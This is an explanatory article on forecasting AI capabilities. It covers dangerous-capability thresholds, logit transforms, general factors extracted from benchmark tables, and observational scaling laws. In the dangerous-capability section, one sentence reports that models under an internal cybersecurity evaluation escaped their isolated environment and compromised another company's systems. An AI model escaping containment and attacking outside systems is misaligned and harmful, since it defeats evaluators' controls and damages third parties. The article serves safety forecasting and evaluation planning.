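# General capability factors from many AI benchmarks, and their use in forecasting dangerous capabilities

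## Why forecasters look for one scale behind many test scores

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A model's score is usually the share of problems it solves. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME consists of much harder problems in the style of an American high-school competition. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so forecasters try to summarize each model's scores on many benchmarks with one or a few numbers. They project those numbers forward in time, then convert them into an expected score on a test they care about. In AI safety, that test often measures a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone produce a pathogen.

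### Dangerous capability tests and thresholds

A model can score well on a difficult task without being dangerous. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes two kinds of test in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). Ordinary benchmarks measure whether a model can perform a task, while dangerous capability tests try to measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a specified harm than the tools that actor already has. The two results can differ. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people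 completed the multi-stage practical work.

Many tests of hazardous skills are benchmarks. Cybench, for example, measures a model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) includes that rate among the scores it forecasts. Such a forecast predicts only the score. How much harm a given score implies has to be judged separately, because it depends on who uses the model and what else they need to cause harm.

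A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability in a hazardous domain at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced such thresholds as "Critical Capability Levels" and committed to running "early warning evaluations" often enough to have warning before a model reaches one. Capability levels remain a core component of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A post by Google DeepMind (2025), extended in April 2026, describes another type, "Tracked Capability Levels", for certain domains.

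Frequent testing gives some warning, but safeguards take time to build. Under the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, if a model reached a threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add protective measures such as more precise tests. A developer that could predict a year ahead when a model would reach the threshold would have a better chance of avoiding that choice.

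The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to forecast their models' capabilities. Its provisions on severe risks are available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories normally define risk tiers by model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has reached. For each risk with such tiers, signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

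Evaluators also need a reasonable idea of a model's abilities before they test it, if only to decide how strong the containment should be. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. CSIS also describes this incident.

### Why a pass rate is hard to extrapolate

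Plotting successive models' scores on the relevant test and extending the line is a poor way to forecast a crossing, because a pass rate cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. On a hard test, early models all score near zero, so their scores hardly reflect the real differences between them. Scores then climb, sometimes very quickly, and flatten as they approach the maximum. The benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that further progress no longer shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years, which is short for forecasting several years ahead.

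The same model can score near the top of one test and near the bottom of another. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. GSM8K had little room left to measure improvement in GPT-4's successors, and OTIS Mock AIME was still too hard to measure much.

OTIS Mock AIME scores also show how straight-line forecasts can fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 7%, six percentage points more than GPT-4 fifteen months earlier. A forecaster who extended that line by six months would have expected about 9% in December 2024. OpenAI's o1, released that month, scored 73%. A forecaster who then extended the steep rise from o1-preview (31% in September) to o1 would have predicted that scores would pass 100% about two months later.

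Statisticians deal with bounded scores by means of the sigmoid, the S-shaped function

1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which turns any number x, however large or small, into a value between 0 and 1. Its inverse, the logit, turns a score p back into an unbounded number. It is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A logit of −2 corresponds to a score of 12%, a logit of 0 to 50%, and a logit of +2 to 88%. Equal steps in the logit therefore produce unequal steps in the score: going from −2 to 0 adds 38 percentage points, while going from +2 to +4 adds only 10, from 88% to 98%. If ability grows steadily on the logit scale, the pass rate will follow the familiar pattern of a flat start, a steep middle and a flat end, without any change in the underlying pace.

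The scores from Epoch AI's data look as follows after this conversion. The logits come from the rounded scores.

| Model | Release | Score on OTIS Mock AIME | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1% | −4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 7% | −2.6 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 31% | −0.8 |
| o1 (medium setting) | December 2024 | 73% | +1.0 |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | August 2025 | 91% | +2.3 |

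The conversion improves the second forecaster's prediction for August 2025, which is now just above 99%. That is higher than GPT-5's actual score of 91%, but it is a possible score. The conversion helps the first forecaster much less. Extending the logits from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 14% for December 2024, still far below 73%. Progress on competition mathematics sped up with the arrival of the o1 models, which worked through long chains of reasoning before answering. Using a sigmoid corrects for the shape of the score scale, but it doesn't let forecasters predict a change of pace like this one.

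The logit also magnifies noise at the ends of the scale. A reported 1% could be from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding, a range of 1.1 logits. At 50%, the same rounding spans only 0.04 logits. A trend based on a few scores near the floor of one benchmark is therefore very uncertain, however the forecaster draws it. Scores on other benchmarks, where the same models scored in the middle of the range, would carry more information about how the models compare.

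### Training compute as the horizontal axis

A forecaster who has chosen a sigmoid for the vertical axis still needs a variable for the horizontal axis. The older choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would take about 8.4 × 10^22 operations to train.

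As Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, recount, Finnveden (2020) and Owen (2024) explored linear and sigmoidal curves for extrapolating benchmark performance, with compute or a model's error in predicting text as the starting point. In the sigmoidal version, written here for scores, the relationship is

logit(score) ≈ a + b × log(compute).

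The forecaster fits a and b to existing models, then uses them to predict the score at a larger amount of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds one logit on some task, a family of models that scores 12% at 10^23 operations should score 50% at 10^25 and 88% at 10^27. This is useful because developers choose the amount of compute in advance, so the forecast can be made before the model exists.

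The values of a and b differ between model families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains in much the same way, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family, general benchmark performance rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But a single family typically has only three to five models to fit, and the resulting curve applies only to that training recipe. Owen pooled public models from different families, which gives more data but mixes recipes that turn compute into ability at different rates.

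The differences are large. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral 7B, LLaMA-65B and Falcon-180B all score 54% on GSM8K, although they have roughly 7, 65 and 180 billion parameters. Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so a small model can compensate for its size by training on more text. But Mistral 7B would have needed about 26 times as much text as Falcon-180B to match its compute. A better training recipe is the more likely explanation for how it made up most of the gap in size.

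Some of this can be corrected. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would be optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Owen adjusts for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that should, under a standard scaling law, produce the same error in predicting text. The adjustment doesn't account for better data or algorithms, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that these improvements will cause a compute curve from one model family to underestimate future scores.

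The compute used in the initial training run also doesn't account for what happens to a model afterwards. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 22% on OTIS Mock AIME when it answers directly, 47% when it can use up to 16,000 tokens to reason first, and 58% with up to 64,000. The same amount of training compute therefore corresponds to at least three different scores for this model.

The second problem with forecasting from training compute is that, as Pimpale and colleagues noted, by February 2025 developers no longer published it for most frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Outsiders therefore lack this input for the models most likely to cross a dangerous capability threshold first.

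### Letting other benchmarks supply the axis

Ruan and colleagues propose predicting a model's score on a task from its general abilities instead of its training compute. They suppose that compute produces a small number of general abilities, at a rate that depends on the model family, and that these abilities determine the score on any particular task in the same way for all families. If so, a forecaster can measure the abilities from standard benchmark scores and doesn't need to know the compute. Similarly, a student's marks in mathematics and chemistry would probably predict their physics mark better than the hours they spent studying, since the marks already reflect how much they got out of those hours.

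In practice the forecaster takes a table of models and benchmarks and reduces each model's row to one or a few numbers, for instance by means of principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores. Those numbers go on the horizontal axis. The score to be predicted, on what may be called the target task, goes on the vertical axis, and a sigmoid connects the two. Ruan and colleagues call the result an observational scaling law, because it rests on observing models that already exist and requires no new training runs. It can include GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not disclosed, alongside open models from many families. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks together, the three models with 54% on GSM8K lie within 2.3 points of one another, despite their very different sizes. (This is partly by construction, as GSM8K is one of the inputs.)

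The idea has a precedent in psychology. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed that a single "general factor" accounted for much of the overlap. One factor also often captures most of what AI benchmarks have in common; *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put its share at 74.5%. In both cases the factor summarizes correlations, and its existence does not establish a single underlying mechanism.

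A forecaster who uses an observational scaling law cannot start from a planned training budget. As Pimpale and colleagues point out, the law can predict results for a new model family only after someone has run its models on several benchmarks. To forecast results for models that do not yet exist, the forecaster must also extrapolate where they will fall on the general capability scale.

A single scale may also be a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, because CSIS holds that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains as they become more intelligent. One reason is that biological and nuclear weapons require materials and facilities that no model supplies, which affects the harm more than the test score. Another is that developers' training methods favour skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding. If this makes cyber skills improve faster than others, a model's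 average over many benchmarks would understate its cyber skills.

Whether benchmark scores can provide a common scale depends on how forecasters build it from an incomplete table of scores, how well it predicts scores not used to build it, and which abilities it misses.

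## Extracting a general factor from a table of benchmark scores

To extract a general factor, an analyst arranges the scores in a table, puts the benchmarks on a common scale, and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. Much of the disagreement between published results comes from choices made before this last step, such as which models to include and how to fill gaps in the table.

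### Assembling the score matrix

A score matrix has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ruan and colleagues compiled scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K mathematics, HumanEval programming, TruthfulQA truthfulness and XWinograd multilingual ability, while ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande test common-sense reasoning. All 77 were base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. A separate analysis of models trained as assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave similar results. The scores came from leaderboards that test every model in the same way, or from the researchers' own runs with standard software. Consistent testing matters because a different prompt can change a model's score, and the analysis has no way to separate that effect from a difference in ability.

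Tables that include frontier models are rarely as complete. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, mostly from developers' own reports. More than half the cells are empty. Early models have no scores on benchmarks that did not exist yet, and recent models often have none on older benchmarks that developers no longer report. The table has MMLU scores for 77% of the models, but only 21% have scores on SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of fixing real software bugs.

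The simplest way to handle missing scores is to keep only the models with a score on every benchmark in the analysis. Krakauer did this for his main results, which left him with 19 models and five benchmarks. The alternative is imputation, or filling each gap with an estimate. Ruan and colleagues, who had to fill less than 1% of their cells, used the components themselves to do this. In the usual version of this method, the analyst starts with rough guesses, extracts the components, replaces the guesses with the values the components imply, and repeats until the values settle. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes another approach, which fills each missing score with an average of the five most similar models' scores on that benchmark, giving the closest models more weight.

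Imputed scores look as certain as real ones in the finished table. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, avoid this by estimating the factors from only the observed cells and giving each estimate a margin of error. But their theory assumes that every cell is equally likely to be empty. That may be true when an evaluator runs each model on a random selection of questions, but it isn't true of a table like Krakauer's, where a model's age largely determines which scores exist.

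### Centring, scaling and finding the components

Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how much models' scores vary. Subtracting each benchmark's mean from its scores (centring) removes the difference in difficulty, and then dividing by the standard deviation (scaling) removes the difference in variation. On a benchmark with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, a score of 80% becomes +1.5.

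Without scaling the benchmarks to equal variance, an analyst can find a dominant component even when the benchmarks are unrelated. If two benchmarks have uncorrelated scores with standard deviations of 30 and 10 points, their variances are 900 and 100, so the first component consists entirely of the benchmark with the wider spread and explains 90% of the variance. After scaling, each component explains half. But scaling can also amplify noise. When nearly all models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the small differences that remain are mostly noise, and scaling gives them as much weight as the differences on a benchmark that still separates the models.

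The first principal component, PC-1, is the weighted sum of the standardized scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights constrained to add up to 1. PC-2 is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with PC-1, and so on. Each component's weights form an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, which holds the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, and its variance is the corresponding eigenvalue. Since every standardized benchmark has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues for T benchmarks add up to T, and a component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by T.

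If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the calculation fits on one line. The correlation matrix then has 1 on its diagonal and r everywhere else, and by symmetry PC-1 gives every benchmark the same weight. Applying the matrix to equal weights multiplies them by the sum of a row, which is one 1 and T − 1 copies of r. So

share of PC-1 = (1 + (T − 1)r) / T.

For 12 tests with r = 0.73, the first component has an eigenvalue of 9.03 and accounts for 75% of the variance. The other eleven have eigenvalues of 0.27, or about 2% of the variance each. The number of tests and the correlation, which is a mean, come from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), a study of 591 models. Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its own collection. Its correlations were nearly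 as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks of the same kind.

The formula also works fairly well when the correlations vary. In one of Krakauer's analyses, five benchmarks have a mean correlation of 0.71. The formula gives a share of 77%, which is what he found. As the number of tests grows, the share approaches r. "One factor explains 75% of the variance" therefore means little more than "the tests correlate at about 0.73 on average".

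A share of 75% can also leave substantial errors on individual benchmarks. If a factor explains 75% of a benchmark's variance, the typical residual is the square root of the remaining 25%, or half a standard deviation. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is an error of about 10 points, even for the models used to fit the factor. The error would be about 6 points with a share of 90% and 14 points with a share of 50%.

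### Reading the weights and loadings

In Ruan and colleagues' data, PC-1 explains nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together explain about 97%. They interpret PC-1 as general capability because it is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. PC-2 emphasizes mathematics and coding, so they call it reasoning capability, and PC-3 mostly reflects programming. These labels are the researchers' interpretation of the weights, since the calculation uses only the scores and not the content of the tests. If another benchmark replaced HumanEval, there might be no programming component.

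Some studies report component weights and others report loadings, so the numbers need converting before they can be compared. Krakauer reports PC-1 weights between 0.44 and 0.46. Weights of this size are expected with five benchmarks, because five equal weights whose squares add up to one would each be 0.45. Multiplying a weight by the square root of the eigenvalue gives a loading in the usual sense, the correlation between the benchmark and the component. Krakauer's first eigenvalue is 4.50, so his loadings are around 0.95. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports loadings directly, and all ten exceed 0.76. The general factor therefore correlates more strongly with each of Krakauer's benchmarks than with the weakest of those ten, even though Krakauer's published weights are smaller than all ten loadings.

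### Principal components and factor analysis

Principal component analysis summarizes everything in the table, including noise and whatever is peculiar to one test. Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from. With a single factor, the model is

standardized score = loading × the model's general ability + a remainder specific to the benchmark.

The remainders of different benchmarks are uncorrelated by assumption, so the correlation between two benchmarks comes entirely from the shared factor and equals the product of their loadings. The squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, and the rest is the benchmark's "uniqueness". For the 12 tests that all correlate at 0.73, each loading is √0.73, or 0.85, and the factor explains 73% of the variance. PC-1 explained 75% because it also includes a little of each test's unique variance. With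 five such tests, the factor would still explain 73%, but PC-1 would explain 78%.

The choice between principal component analysis and factor analysis changes little for a dominant first factor, but it matters more for the smaller ones. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on each of 44 tasks and applied both methods to the scores. They extracted eight factors, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist question answering and graduate-level reasoning. Beyond the strongest dimension, the principal components resembled the factors only partly, and the rankings of models on corresponding dimensions correlated at between 0.49 and 0.73. Some components depended on a single dominant task.

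Maimon and colleagues conclude that factor analysis recovers shared skills better than principal component analysis. They base this partly on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, while the equivalent average of principal components reached only 0.28. But a plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86. Agreement with human preferences is therefore a poor reason to choose factor analysis, although the method may still be better for finding which tasks belong together.

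Eight factors and one general factor can describe the same data. Suppose a mathematics test has loadings of 0.8 on a general factor and 0.4 on a second factor, and a writing test has loadings of 0.8 and −0.4. An analyst can rotate the two factors by 45 degrees without changing the fit, which gives the mathematics test loadings of 0.85 and 0.28 and the writing test loadings of 0.28 and 0.85. Both versions imply a correlation of 0.48 between the tests. In the first version, models have a general ability and a leaning towards mathematics or writing. In the second, they have a mathematical skill and a writing skill, each of which helps a little with the other test. Analysts often prefer the second kind of solution because its factors are easier to name, but the absence of a general factor in it doesn't mean that the tests are uncorrelated.

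### Deciding how many factors to keep

With T benchmarks there are always T components, and most of them are noise. A common rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, because the others each explain less variance than a single benchmark does. Maimon and colleagues combined this rule with a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance. They chose eight factors, then tested that choice against other numbers. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the additional factors were redundant.

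The Kaiser criterion tends to keep too many components when there are few models, because unrelated columns correlate by accident. Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst shuffles each column separately, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks, and computes the eigenvalues again. After thousands of repetitions, the analyst keeps only the components whose real eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. In Krakauer's table of nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue is 1.49, which meets the Kaiser criterion, but parallel analysis rejects it because the threshold from shuffled data is 1.92.

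Krakauer ran parallel analysis on seven combinations of models and benchmarks, and it kept exactly one factor every time. This is good evidence that the first factor is real, but much weaker evidence that there is no second one. With 19 models and five benchmarks, for instance, the first eigenvalue was 4.50, against a threshold of 2.06. The five eigenvalues must add up to 5, so only 0.50 was left for the other four, while the threshold for the second was 1.48. No second factor could have passed. The same is true of six of the seven analyses, all but the one with nine models. When one factor is this strong, a test for smaller factors has to remove it first and then check the residuals for structure.

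### Why the variance shares differ

In published studies, the first factor accounts for about half to 90% of the variance in benchmark scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed results from HELM, a large suite of language tasks, and found three factors.

| Study | Data | Method | Factors kept | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, HELM tasks | Factor analysis | 3 | 82% for all three |
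| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 tests | Principal components | 3 | Nearly 80% for the first, about 97% for all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis | General factor plus group factors | About 66% for the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tests | Factor analysis | 8 | At least 85% for all eight (their cut-off) |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | Principal components | 1 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
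| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 tests | Factor analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with 8 or more scores, tests from 2023 onwards | Principal components | 1, plus 1 borderline | About half for the first |

The figures for several factors together are not comparable with those for one factor. Some of the variation among the single-factor figures comes from the method. For example, Ilić and Gignac's 66% is lower than the 75% that the formula gives for their tests, partly because their model assigns some of the shared variance to narrower groups of tests.

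The spread of the models' release dates probably makes more difference. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 among models released within a few months of each other. If an analyst pools models from several years, and general progress adds three times as much variance to each benchmark as there was among contemporaries, the correlation rises to (0.5 + 3) / (1 + 3), or 0.88. With twelve such benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance rises from 54% to 89%, even though the correlation among models of the same age is still 0.5. In Epoch AI's data, the models with scores on METR's time-horizon measure range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other benchmarks.

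Krakauer measured the effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only the deviations from it. The trend accounted for from 47% of the variance on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Removing it reduced PC-1's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All the correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, so models that score above the trend on one benchmark tend to do so on the others. A forecast of whether next year's models will be better at most things can count the common trend as signal and use the 90% figure, but the 77% figure is more relevant to judging which of two new models is more likely to be good at a particular task.

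The share also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues' eight tests are all short text problems. Epoch AI used a more varied collection that includes video questions, computer-aided design, games and operating a desktop computer, and found the lowest share. With many benchmarks, a share of half corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.5. An unusual enough test might not correlate with the others at all. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test that involves completing patterns of shapes. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a strong general factor partly reflects the kind of test evaluators choose.

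Imputation can raise or lower the share. If the software fills a gap with the scores of similar models, the new value leaves out the model's own peculiarities, and the benchmarks appear to agree more than they do. But developers and evaluators often run the hardest tests only on the strongest models. A weak model's missing score is then based entirely on stronger models, which makes the weak model look too good on the hard test and lowers the test's correlation with easier ones. Epoch AI's data have many gaps, so imputation may account for some of the difference between its figure and the others. Epoch AI also converted scores to logits before filling the gaps, and this conversion magnifies the noise near 0% and 100%.

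In very small samples, PC-1 may explain a large share of the variance by chance. Krakauer reports that its share across four benchmarks fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 64% among the four models released from September 2024 onwards. In his shuffled data for seven models and four benchmarks, the 95% threshold for the first eigenvalue was 2.56, which divided by the number of benchmarks is also 64%. Unrelated tests would therefore produce a share that high in one in twenty samples of seven models, and more often in samples of four. Krakauer says that the two factors he finds for this period are a descriptive observation that he cannot confirm statistically.

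His comparison of the two earlier periods has somewhat more support. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for seven released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialization, as developers' designs and training methods began to diverge. Another explanation is that the tests had become too easy. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups, and when scores bunch near the maximum, noise makes up more of the remaining variation and correlations fall. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

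### The second component

What remains after the general factor is of particular interest to anyone forecasting a specialized skill. Epoch AI has the most concrete description of it. In its data the first component gives positive weights to every benchmark, with fairly similar weights for tests as different as GPQA Diamond (0.30) and Balrog (0.27), a set of video games. The second component sets some benchmarks against others:

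| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual prediction of physical events | −0.28 |
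| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

These seven account for over 80% of the squared weights. A model scores high on this component if, relative to its general level, it is better at agentic tasks (those that take many actions to complete) and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

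Epoch AI regards the result as suggestive. In its parallel analysis, the second component was on the border of statistical significance, and the remaining components were no larger than random data would produce. The ten models come from two developers, and several are successive versions of the same model, so they amount to fewer than ten independent observations. Imputation may also have strengthened the pattern, if the software filled gaps in one Claude model's scores with scores from other Claude models. In the result's favour, the component matches what Epoch AI takes to be Anthropic's known priority, agentic coding. The result also bears on the dispute over why one factor dominates, because it suggests that a developer can improve one group of skills without improving the others. The data stop around the release of Google's Gemini 3, so they cannot show whether the contrast persists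 among 2026 models.

A single ability can produce two components when some tests are easy and others hard, so a second component is not necessarily evidence of a second ability. For example, suppose three models have abilities of −2, 0 and +2 on an unbounded scale, and their scores on two tests follow a sigmoid. They score 50%, 88% and 98% on the easy test, and 2%, 12% and 50% on the hard one. The step from the weakest model to the middle one adds 38 points on the easy test and 10 on the hard test, while the step from the middle model to the strongest adds 10 and 38. One component cannot reproduce both sets of scores, so a second appears that contrasts easy tests with hard ones, even though the models differ in only one ability.

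This kind of effect could partly explain Krakauer's PC-2. The component accounts for 7% of the variance and contrasts GSM8K and HumanEval with MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond. He interprets this as a contrast between executing procedures and reasoning. But models also approached the maximum score earlier on GSM8K and HumanEval, and he used percentages without converting them to logits. Epoch AI reduces this problem by converting scores to logits, so its second component is harder to dismiss as this kind of effect.

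After removing PC-1, Krakauer found that the ten correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24 and that seven were negative. He infers that models gain one kind of ability at the expense of another. Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing PC-1. When PC-1 weights five benchmarks almost equally, removing it makes each model's five residuals sum to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. If the residuals are also about equally large, their average correlation must be close to −1 / (5 − 1), or −0.25. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. The differences between pairs are more informative. The correlation was still +0.59 for MATH and GPQA Diamond and +0.53 for GSM8K and HumanEval, but −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

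### Whether the factor measures ability or size

Bigger language models do better on almost every benchmark, so size causes much of the correlation between scores and might explain the general factor. Shoe size and spelling scores are similarly correlated among pupils aged 5 to 15 because both rise with age. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that researchers using the usual methods mistake model size for ability. His concern is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for people, doesn't account for model size, so it produces a dominant factor that is a proxy for the number of parameters. Kearns makes the same criticism of the first principal component in observational scaling laws. He adds that principal components include measurement error, so they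 overfit the observed benchmarks and generalize less well to new ones.

In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, a model's size helps to predict its capabilities, as in a scaling law, and those capabilities predict its benchmark scores with some measurement error, as in factor analysis. Kearns fitted all three approaches to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. After accounting for the number of adjustable values, he found that his model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. His model also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than an observational scaling law did.

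The criticism mainly affects how the factor is interpreted. If size makes models better at many things, a factor that follows size may still be a good measure of how capable they are, just as age is a fair guide to how well a child can spell. Ruan and colleagues count the factor's rise with training compute within each family in favour of their approach. Across families, models of very different sizes can have similar ability, like the three that tie on GSM8K. A factor that merely counted parameters would rank them far apart. Size is a more serious problem when nearly all the models in the table come from a few similar families, because few cases can then distinguish ability from size. Forecasts could also go wrong if the link between size and skill changes, for instance when developers get better results from small models through additional training.

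### How far the factor depends on the sample

A model's position on a general factor can change when the analyst adds another model or benchmark, because the means, standard deviations and weights all come from the table. Ruan and colleagues warn that this type of analysis "depends heavily on the set of models and benchmarks chosen".

Within a given collection, the factors can be quite stable. Maimon and colleagues left out a random 30% of their models five times, and each of the eight factors reappeared within 14 degrees of its original direction. Leaving out one task at a time moved the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. But the remaining models were still from the same generation, and a forecaster needs factors that hold for models not yet built. When they fitted the factors to earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones, the normalized mean squared error was between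 0.32 and 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the earlier models. They take this to mean that newer models mostly move within the existing structure. That may be right, but an error three or four times as large is a reason for caution about using the same factors for several years.

Krakauer tested the stability of PC-1 by adding models in order of release. With four benchmarks, its direction changed by at most 0.57 degrees at any step. With GPQA Diamond as a fifth, adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees. He calls this a "great rotation" in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent. That description is too strong, because two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical, and would rank most models in nearly the same order. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full set of 19 models moved PC-1 by 5.6 degrees, so the rotation mainly reflects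 the influence of one unusual model in a small sample.

Changing the benchmarks had a larger effect. HumanEval's weight on PC-1 was 0.45 in the five-benchmark set, one of the highest, but 0.20 in a set of six that included MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Only nine models had scores on all six, so the sample of models changed too. Krakauer interprets the lower weight as a sign that programming has become detached from general knowledge over time, but the different models and tests could also explain it.

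Some researchers avoid the dependence by fixing the scales in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which has rubrics for 18 scales, including kinds of reasoning and knowledge, with levels from 0 to 5 and beyond. A language model uses the rubrics to rate how much of each ability a test question demands. The evaluator then measures how an AI model's success rate falls as the demand on one scale rises, and takes the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability on that scale.

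A level on one of these scales keeps its meaning when new models or benchmarks appear, because a written rubric defines it. A general-factor score of +1.5, by contrast, means only that a model is 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the models in the table. The ADeLe scales can also show that two models with the same overall score fail for different reasons, which a single factor cannot show. However, the evaluator has to trust that people chose the right 18 scales and that a language model applies the rubrics correctly. The method also needs results for individual questions, and for many frontier models developers publish only one score per benchmark. Forecasters who work from public tables therefore often have to rely on factors extracted from the scores.

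## Linking the factors to a single task with a sigmoid curve

Forecasting a model's score on a target task requires estimating how scores on that task rise with the factors, using models tested on both the task and the standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues proposed the observational scaling law to do this. Other researchers have since modified it, mostly to relax one of its assumptions.

### The equations

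The law combines three assumptions. In the equations, S stands for a model's factor scores, C for its training compute, and β · S for the weighted sum β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃. The sum has three terms because Ruan and colleagues use the first three principal components.

They assume, to begin with, that a model's score on each standard benchmark, measured from the benchmark's average, is a weighted sum of the factors:

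benchmark score ≈ γ · S

Each benchmark has its own weights γ. Because the relationship is linear, a forecaster can calculate S directly from the benchmark scores.

They also assume that, within a model family, the factors rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

Here θ is what the family gains from additional compute and ν is its starting point. Both differ between families.

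The last assumption connects the factors to the target task:

logit(target score) ≈ β · S + α

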